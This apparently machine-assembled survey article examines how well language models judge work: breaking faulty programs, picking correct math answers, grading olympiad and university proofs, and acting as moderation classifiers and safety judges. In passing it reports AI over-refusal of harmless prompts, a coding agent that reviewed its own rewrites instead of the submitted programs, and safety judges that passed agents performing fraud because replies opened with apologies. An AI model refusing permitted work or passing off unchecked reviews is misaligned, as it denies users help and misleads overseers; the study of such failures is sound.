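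The results can't be compared directly with those on REFUTE because Shi and colleagues kept solutions that random inputs could break, and they counted a program as broken if it crashed or used too much time or memory. REFUTE left out solutions that had failed the contest for exceeding time or memory limits. The system around the model seems to explain only part of the improvement. GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell by less than five points when Shi and colleagues removed any one of the system's main components.

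Every model in the table still solved problems at a higher rate than it broke wrong solutions. Guessing almost never succeeds at either task, so these scores need no correction for it. The difference is smallest for DeepSeek V3.2, at 17 percentage points. Turning off its reasoning cut its solving rate by about a quarter and its rate of breaking wrong solutions by almost two thirds, so finding flaws seems to depend more on reasoning than writing solutions does.

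A judge that can run code may still not test its suspicions. Farrag also had OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run them. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, some of which may have real defects. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only the repair. It ran the original program just once, although running it on a suspect input could have shown whether the fault was real.

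## Judging mathematics, from final answers to full proofs

Contest problems with whole-number answers are as easy to score as programs, because a script can compare an answer with the known one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested whether models can pick out their own right answers on 86 problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. Each model attempted every problem eight times and then chose one of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reached the right answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems but chose it on only 41.9%.

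This looks like a model that acts better than it judges, but 54.7% is what a perfect judge would have scored by choosing among the eight answers. The acting score is the model's accuracy on a single attempt, which follows from Jain's other figures. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible gain from choosing, so if s is its accuracy on one attempt,

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36

and s is about 34.7. Picking an answer at random would have scored 34.7%, and the model's own choices raised that by seven points out of a possible 20. Its judgments were weak but better than chance, so this isn't a reverse gap. The model did pass over a right answer on 11 problems, but on some of those it may have been right only once in eight attempts, and so have usually failed as an actor too.

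Jain concludes that the shortfall grows as models get better at solving. This conclusion is based on two models, which recovered similar shares of their possible gains (36% for GPT-5.4-mini and 43% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash). Using an outside judge changed the score little. A stronger model from another family raised it by 3.5 points (three of 86 problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems).

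A solver can also choose without judging, by taking its most frequent answer. A judge could pick a right answer that appeared only once among repeated wrong ones, but a vote never can. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) replaces the vote with a check of the reasoning behind each distinct answer, and varies only the model that does the checking. Models called their own reasoning sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, which made self-checking worse overall than voting. This doesn't show that self-checking was worse than a random pick.

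### Hard problems and strong solvers

How well a model judges answers depends on what it is judging. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 now-superseded models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all 15, including its own. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average rate at which the models failed it.

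The judges rejected more right answers as the questions got harder, but their success at catching wrong answers showed no consistent trend. Individual verdicts suggest that the judges often compared the answer with their own, which was more likely to be wrong on a hard question. Lin and colleagues saw only weak signs of this habit in their judges, so it probably varies with the model and the prompt.

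The solver's strength mainly affected verdicts on wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the gap was not merely due to the strong solver failing on harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which made their mistakes easier to spot, while strong models reasoned consistently from an early mistake, such as a missed case, through to the end.

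This supports Song and colleagues' remark that a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle. As a model gets better at solving problems, its score for judging its own work can therefore fall even if its skill at judging stays the same. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini probably missed its own errors because they were hard to see, not because it was lenient towards itself.

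On the hardest mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy in judging levelled off at about 65% (0.3 after correction for chance) as solving ability rose. Any model that solved more than 30% of these problems would therefore have acted better than it judged. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy kept rising steadily with solving ability.

### Verifier gain

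A judge can be useful without being very accurate, because a solver that gets an answer rejected can try again. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures this usefulness with a quantity called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts, so this is essentially the gain from filtering that Song and colleagues measure, applied to any pair of solver and judge. Suppose a solver is right half the time, and two judges each assess the same 100 of its answers.

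| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 50 | Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | Accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 | 25 | 70% | 64% | 14 points |
| Strict | 25 | 5 | 70% | 83% | 33 points |

The judges are equally accurate, but the strict one is much more useful to a solver that can keep trying. The strict judge rejects half of the right answers, so the solver only needs more attempts.

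The formula can overestimate the improvement. If the solver always gets 50 of the problems right and never solves the other 50, the real gain from trying again is zero with either judge. The paper tested the formula on 144 pairs of solver and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, so the measure is a reasonable way to rank judges even where it overstates the improvement.

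Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least from checking their own answers, and better solvers gained no more than worse ones. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models improved somewhat, while the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek models hardly improved.

One cause may be that judges are lenient towards familiar reasoning. The more a solver's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more of its wrong answers the judge accepted. Another possible cause is that strong models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but if this explanation is right, a gain near zero doesn't show that a model judges badly, because the model may have left few errors for a second check to find.

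Gains were larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Davidson and colleagues found an exception to this reasoning in half-learned facts, where the gap was positive.

### Grading full proofs

A correct final answer can come from a wrong argument, and many problems require a proof instead of a final answer. In both cases, a judge has to follow a long chain of reasoning and decide how serious each gap is. Graders at olympiads, the most demanding school competitions, score each proof from 0 to 7.

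In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with problems from the 2025 United States olympiad. They took correct solutions and planted errors worth a chosen number of points, such as a vague definition or an unjustified use of a known result. Two experts then graded the 48 resulting proofs, as did 14 of the study's 20 models.

The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

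κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of proofs that received grade i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two had graded independently with the same mix of grades. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached 0.53. Not knowing how to solve a problem can't fully explain why models stayed below 0.70 when they were given the solution. Similarly, in Sinha and colleagues' tests, showing models a correct program did little to help them break a wrong one.

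Three of the four models reported in most detail were too generous. Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.4 points too many and Kimi K2.5 2.2 points too many, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 too few. Part of the problem was how the researchers asked for the grade. In a second method, the model first argued for each of the eight possible grades and then rated how fair those arguments were, with more attempts at the grades that looked promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5 27B's from 0.30 to 0.57, so both models could judge the proofs better than their ordinary grades suggested. The method needs a reference solution, which a grader of new mathematics won't have.

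### University-level proofs

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven models graded the same proofs with a marking scheme for each problem. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

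The false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick in this table are calculated from the other figures. The same calculation reproduces DeepSeek-V3's published rate to within 0.1 points.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Corrected judging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.48 |
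| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts' rate, but only because many of its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out. False acceptance rates were high partly because the pass mark was strict. A proof with a single small mistake that didn't affect the rest of the argument scored 0.75 and counted as flawed.

GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model in the same line as GPT-5.2 Pro, wrote passing proofs for 76.8% of the problems. If GPT-5.2 Pro can write proofs at least as well, it has a reverse gap of more than 0.2. However, the grading prompt required judges to give a score before any explanation, whereas solvers could write thousands of words before reaching a conclusion. This particularly disadvantages judges such as Llama 4 Maverick, which don't reason privately before they reply.

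The judges' errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 too high, while in complex analysis, scores from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the harsh judges penalized standard steps that experts let pass. The inflation in combinatorics may partly reflect how bad the proofs were, since a lenient judge can inflate scores more when more of the proofs are flawed. As a solver, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems.

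After adjusting for the quality of the proofs, judges showed negligible leniency towards their own family of models. This differs from the results in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, possibly because a detailed marking scheme leaves less room for such a preference. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

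### Models that write better than they grade

A fair comparison of the two roles requires the same models and the same problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes close. Experts graded various models' proofs for 30 hard problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Without a reference solution, five of those models also sorted 1,000 proofs, written by Google's internal models for the same problems, into "correct", "almost", "partial" and "incorrect". The four categories were about equally common, so a judge that guessed would be right 25% of the time.

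| Model | Points earned writing proofs | Proofs sorted correctly | Corrected grading score | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 0.30 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 0.26 | +0.08 |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 0.39 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 0.34 | −0.32 |

The first three models graded proofs better than they wrote them. The last, a version of the system Google used to reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, wrote far better proofs than the others but didn't grade proofs more accurately. It is the clearest candidate in these studies for a system that solves problems well but grades badly.

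This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, though, because a writer earns partial credit for an incomplete proof while a judge gets none for labeling a "correct" proof "almost". The gold-medal version was the best grader of the five when measured by average distance from the experts' grades.

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* how much the four categories matter. They tested three graders, all based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same 1,000 proofs. They also scored the graders on the simpler question of whether a proof deserved at least 6 points out of 7.

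| Grader | Proofs sorted correctly | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Corrected pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 28.1% | 17.2% | 26.1% | 0.57 |
| Strict instructions, with three earlier attempts at the problem | 49.8% | 26.9% | 8.8% | 0.64 |
| Luong and colleagues' grader, with a reference solution | 59.4% | 31.7% | 6.2% | 0.62 |

The strict grader was hardly better than chance at sorting proofs into four categories, but it was decent at judging whether a proof should pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.57 on this pass-or-fail question, compared with 0.26 on the four-way test, which widens the lead of its judging score over its proof-writing score from 0.08 to 0.39. A similar rise would bring the gold-medal version's judging score to about 0.65, equal to its score for writing proofs. Its lower score for judging proofs than for writing them may therefore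 come largely from the four-way scoring.

In the strictest version of the test, a model grades its own proofs. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one proof for each of 90 problems proposed for past IMOs and then grade the results. The model separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, so it showed no sign of a reverse gap on that question. It was worse at assigning partial credit. It almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to proofs that made no real progress, and its kappa with the human grades was only 0.43.

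Grading proofs is difficult partly because fair partial credit requires knowing how far an unfinished argument is from a complete proof. A model may be unable to finish the argument, even if it can solve the problem another way. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore gave the model human solutions and had it find the one most similar to the proof, then write a marking scheme from that solution before grading. The kappa rose to as much as 0.72. Averaging several ordinary grades didn't consistently help, so the improvement didn't come just from using more computation.

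### Accurate averages from unreliable grades

Luong and colleagues also report much more encouraging results for an automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard problems, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.93 for 14 public systems and at 0.87 for 170 of Google's internal systems. These correlations are compatible with the poor results for sorting single proofs, because the grader had reference solutions and marking guidelines. Each score was also an average over 30 problems, so many errors on single proofs cancelled out.

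Correlation also ignores constant bias, so a grader that gave every system two points too many would still have a correlation of 1. Such a grader can rank systems well while misgrading many proofs. Luong and colleagues recommend having humans confirm individual grades.

### Graders inside a proof-writing system

Grading errors on single proofs matter more when a model uses the grades to improve its own work. In many systems, one copy of a model writes a proof, another grades it, and the first revises it in response to the criticism. Dang and colleagues describe how this can end in a "cognitive well", a polished but wrong proof that the grader accepts, because each revision fixes only the faults the grader detects. The skeptics who doubted that checking is easy predicted the same effect for training.

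The most striking example is Huang and Yang's system, also based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 28 of the 30 hard problems, it produced a proof that its internal grader gave full marks five times in a row, yet the experts awarded the system only 24.8% of the points. When Dang and colleagues ran the system once, they found only one wrong proof that the internal grader had accepted, though they relied on an automatic grader that misses some false acceptances. The accepted text included an admission that the solution was incomplete. Dang and colleagues trace the original failures to a loophole in the internal grader's instructions, so these failures may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability to judge.

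Asking a judge for several verdicts is a common precaution, but it helps only if the verdicts vary. If a judge has a 30% chance of passing each flawed proof, independently each time, it will pass only 2.7% of them three times in a row, but if it always passes the same 30%, repetition changes nothing. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the share of proofs on which all verdicts agreed fell only slowly for two open models as the number of verdicts rose from one to seven. Many wrong verdicts are therefore probably stable, so repetition won't remove them.

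Dang and colleagues' system rewrites each doubtful step in a proof as a separate statement, then has fresh copies of the model try both to prove and to disprove it without seeing the original argument. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 problems. A version without this stage scored 34.3%, even when it used as much computation on every problem as the full system used on its hardest.

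The system uses the strict grader, although that grader sorts proofs less accurately than the others, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt, whereas a false acceptance can end the search with a wrong proof. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, the system scored 85.7% according to Luong and colleagues' automatic grader, up from 23.8% for a single attempt. The extra attempts account for some of that rise, but the model's own verdicts were good enough to guide the search.

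### Formal checking of new mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt.

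Experts can't grade research at that speed. They spent more than 1,000 hours grading the university-level proofs in QEDBENCH, and those were answers to textbook and exam problems. New results also have no reference solution or marking scheme, which model judges relied on for most of their better scores.

About 45% of the papers avoided this difficulty by including proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and results already proved, so a sign error that invalidates a step makes the check fail. A model can write the code, but a small conventional program checks it, so polished writing can't influence the result.

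The other 400 or so papers still depend on human readers or model judges to check them. Their lack of Lean code is not evidence that they are wrong, since a proof can be right even if no one has translated it into Lean. The three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate either, because they count only errors found within a day.

Even with formal checking, someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the checker confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. In QEDBENCH, for example, models completed a proof about arbitrary graphs by assuming that the graph was finite. A formal proof of the finite version would pass the check, and only a comparison with the original problem would reveal the change. That comparison usually takes much less work than grading the proof, because it involves only the statement and the definitions it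 uses.

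## Moderation classifiers and safety judges in practical use

No test suite or proof checker can settle whether a chat message is harmful, so many services leave the decision to a moderation classifier that runs alongside the chat model. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, the chat model may decline because of the word "kill". This is over-refusal. The model may instead give the right command but have its answer blocked by the classifier, which is a false rejection. A count of unanswered requests combines the two faults, but fixing over-refusal requires changing the chat model, while fixing false rejections requires a better classifier or a higher threshold (the score above which the classifier blocks a message).

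When users encounter good behavior alongside bad judgment, it is likely because a classifier has blocked a good answer. This is weaker evidence of a reverse gap than a test of a single model, because one model writes the answer and another judges it.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

XSTest and OR-Bench are public sets of prompts that can be used to test chat models for over-refusal and classifiers for false rejections. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones with a similar structure, while OR-Bench concentrates on harmless prompts that look unsafe. In one OR-Bench prompt, the user wants help creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on free speech.

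The harmful prompts are necessary because a system that allows everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines refusals of safe prompts and compliance with harmful ones on XSTest into one error rate, weighted by the number of prompts of each type. A model that refuses everything then has an error rate of 56%, and one that complies with everything has 44%, although neither distinguishes safe prompts from harmful ones. Equal weights, as in balanced accuracy, would give both models 50%.

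*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open chat models. The table gives its OR-Bench results for five of them. The last column is the average of the share of harmless prompts the model didn't refuse and the share of harmful prompts it didn't answer unsafely.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with unsafe replies | Average handled properly |
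|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 85.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 73.8% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03, so models that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to give fewer unsafe replies. Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than Qwen2.5 and still gave more unsafe replies. The rates also depend on the test. Llama 3 8B refused 11% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 4% of those in XSTest. The two model judges that labeled the replies agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, so the figures for unsafe replies are less certain.

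### A classifier and chat models on the same queries

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had the classifier Llama Guard 4 and six chat models label the same queries. About 300 queries sought advice or automated decisions on matters such as credit, visas and hiring. Another 56 concerned more obvious dangers, such as violence, crime and self-harm. The chat models could choose "safe", "dual-use" or "unsafe", but Llama Guard had no "dual-use" label. The "unsafe" shares in this table are 100% minus the published shares for the other labels.

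| Model | Advice, unsafe | Advice, dual-use | Obvious dangers, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 36% | n/a | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 59% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 14% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 16% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 29% | 82% |
| Command A | 1% | 24% | 73% |

Llama Guard labeled more of the advice queries unsafe than any chat model did, although Gemma and Gemini would overtake it if "dual-use" counted as a flag. But it flagged a smaller share of the obvious dangers than five of the six chat models did.

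GPT-4o mini also answered the queries and refused almost none of those seeking advice. A service that used Llama Guard to block unsafe queries would have blocked more than a third of those answers. No expert labeled the queries, so the number of wrong flags is unknown. But GPT-4o mini itself labeled only 3% of the advice queries unsafe, so the mismatch was between the two models, not within GPT-4o mini.

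### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For instance, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and replies for each item on the list, and the classifiers learn from these examples. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as the chat model writes it and can stop it partway through.

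The prototype blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it unusable in a product. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately favored catching harmful content over avoiding false rejections. For the next version, they added many more kinds of permitted content to the constitution, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. They chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful content while keeping false rejections within set limits, such as a rise of at most five percentage points on OR-Bench.

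With these changes, the false rejection rate on Claude.ai fell to about 1.7%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. This rise was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An average over all traffic can hide a larger effect on particular users, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

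*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks suspicious exchanges twice. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chat model's internal activity, screens every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without blocking anyone. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged only 0.05%, so the second check cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

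Cunningham and colleagues also average the probe's scores over neighboring pieces of text, so that one odd word is less likely to trigger a flag. A classifier that checks a reply continuously has many chances to make a mistake, and a single high score can end the reply. If each word had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the classifier would cut off about 1% of harmless 1,000-word replies.

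The 0.05% includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. The original system's figure, 0.38%, came from a different sample and counted conversations instead of queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of designs gives the previous generation a rate of 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs flagged less traffic still, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute.

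A low rate on one model's traffic doesn't carry over to the next model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 launched with much broader classifiers, with a deliberate "safety margin" that blocked content even when it was very likely harmless and sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic announced a narrower version in August 2026.

### Why most flags can be wrong

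When harmful messages are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

| Messages | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
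|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the classifier's 10,940 flags (8.7%) are correct, even though its balanced accuracy is 97%, or 0.94 after correcting for chance. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 99% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags on a benchmark can therefore be a very poor predictor of the share in use.

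If x is the share of messages that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f its false rejection rate, then

share of flags that are right = tx / (tx + f(1 − x))

*Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same effect in internet filtering, where wrong flags become a large part of the total once the false rejection rate is close to the share of traffic the censor is looking for. In the example, half of the flags would be right if the false rejection rate were ten times lower, at about 0.095%. At 0.05%, the classifier would make only 500 wrong flags, and 66% of all flags would be right. But if harmful messages were ten times rarer, the same classifier would make 95 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so only 16% would be right.

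A second check helps because a larger share of the messages it receives are harmful. In the example, 8.7% of the messages flagged by the first classifier are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all messages. Suppose a second classifier confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the wrong ones. About 900 correct flags and 500 wrong ones remain, so 64% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two classifiers together miss nearly 10% of the harmful messages instead of 5%. The gain is also smaller if both tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the probe useful to combine with a separate classifier.

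The share of correct flags matters most when a flag has serious consequences. Withholding one reply is a minor nuisance, but if the service in the first example suspended every user with a flagged message, it would suspend about ten innocent users for each guilty one (assuming one flag per user). A filter can add many more wrong flags if it also blocks whatever its judge refuses to assess. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 38% of the harmless biological sequences.

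### Model judges compared with people

General-purpose models also serve as safety judges, mostly to score other models in tests. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 such models, all since superseded, on which of two replies was safer. The judges agreed with the majority of three trained human raters on 62–71% of 2,303 pairs, and none reached 60% agreement on pairs about self-harm. Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards, because the raters had detailed guidelines that the judges didn't see.

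Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then changed features of the replies that do not affect safety. In one test, they added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of a reply and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. The judges compared this version with the original and should have called a tie, but most preferred the version with the apology. The preference reached 98%, measured as the share of pairs in which the apologetic version won minus the share in which it lost.

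That figure comes from one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, comparing nearly identical texts. In a more realistic test, the two replies came from different models, and putting the apology in front of only one model's replies changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two replies had a larger effect on some judges, of up to 29 points. Either effect could reverse the ranking of two models with similar safety records. Larger judges agreed with people more often but were not consistently harder to sway. A panel of three judges with opposite biases did better than single judges, though apologies and order still influenced its verdicts.

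An AI agent is harder to judge than a chatbot because it takes many steps, and any of them can cause harm. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from several countries tested two agents on tasks involving fraud or sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had acted safely, and people assessed the same records. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

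At the high end of those ranges, the judges may have done no better in some languages than a judge that failed every task. The human raters passed on average 46% of one agent's tasks and 23% of the other's, so such a judge would have disagreed with them on only about 35% of tasks.

The judges were usually more lenient than the people. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges misclassified this as a legitimate request. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. One judge noted that the agent had started the task but still recorded an "outright refusal". In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the people.

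An agent in this exercise could fail by causing harm, refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete one, so a lenient verdict didn't always mean the judge had overlooked harm. Human raters also sometimes disagreed about the same record, so not every discrepancy was the judge's mistake.

### Disagreement over advice

Judges have particular trouble with content that is not obviously dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their six chat models judge GPT-4o mini's answers as well as the queries. On average, two judges gave the same safety verdict on 92% of answers to the English queries about obvious dangers and on 74% of answers to requests for advice. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 for the obvious dangers and −0.04 for advice, which is no better than chance. Most judges called most of the advice safe, so they agreed often without picking out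 the same unsafe answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. If every answer is either safe or unsafe, though, one judge must be wrong whenever two disagree. Pairs of judges disagreed on 26% of the answers on average, so the average judge must have been wrong on at least 13%. But the disagreement may also mean that "safe" has no agreed meaning for advice about credit or visas.

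Single judges were inconsistent too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged two differently worded versions of the same answer, it gave both the same safety verdict only 78% of the time, though some rewordings made the advice more confident or more cautious, which could reasonably affect its safety. Gemini also called a Hindi translation of an answer unsafe because it had no warnings, but called the English original safe although it had none either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that Gemini was better at detecting suitable content than at noticing what was missing.

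### Classifiers that miss more than they flag

Not every classifier leans towards flagging. Yang and colleagues tested seven moderation classifiers on the answers to their disguised questions. The corrected score in this table is the share of unsafe answers caught minus the share of safe answers flagged.

| Classifier | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
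| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 0.51 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 0.35 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.20 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 0.20 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | −0.25 |

Six of the seven classifiers were far more likely to accept an unsafe answer than to flag a safe one. Their accuracy was 81–84%, only slightly above the roughly 80% that a classifier would get by accepting everything. PolyGuard flagged a larger share of the safe answers than of the unsafe ones. On three kinds of disguised question, it flagged more than 98% of the safe answers, as one would expect if it were responding to the question instead of the answer.

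Qwen3Guard can also label an answer as disputed, which is treated as "safe" in the table. Treating those answers as "unsafe" instead raises the share of unsafe answers it catches to 60% and the share of safe answers it flags to 15%, with no change to the classifier or its outputs.

These scores depend on an answer key that came largely from other models. Yang and colleagues accepted a label when three large models agreed and otherwise sent the answer to a fourth. Experts checked samples from both groups. The key also follows a particular policy. For example, it labels as unsafe an accurate translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. YuFeng-XGuard classified the translation as safe, which is a mistake under this policy but might be correct under another.

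### Why the errors lean one way

Developers choose a classifier's threshold, and the choice can make it flag too much on purpose. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful message and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

p > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful message is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1%. The classifier should block a message with a 2% chance of being harmful, even though 98 out of 100 such messages are harmless. A developer may well accept those wrong blocks when the subject is weapons that could kill many people, and Fable 5's safety margin is an example. A developer that worries more about annoying users will set a higher threshold and miss more harmful messages.

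A general-purpose judge usually has no such threshold. It writes a label, and unless the prompt explains the consequences of errors, it has no instruction to flag content that is probably harmless. It may be lenient for other reasons too. Refusals often begin with an apology, so it may treat an apology as a sign of safety. It may also accept content because it overlooks a missing warning or a harmful step in a long record. These tendencies have exceptions, such as Haiku's strict verdicts on advice.

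Because blocking depends on the threshold, a classifier can also block a harmless message without having misjudged it. It may reasonably estimate a 2% chance that the message is harmful, and block it only because the developer set the threshold that low. A chat model that answers the same message may have judged it the same way.

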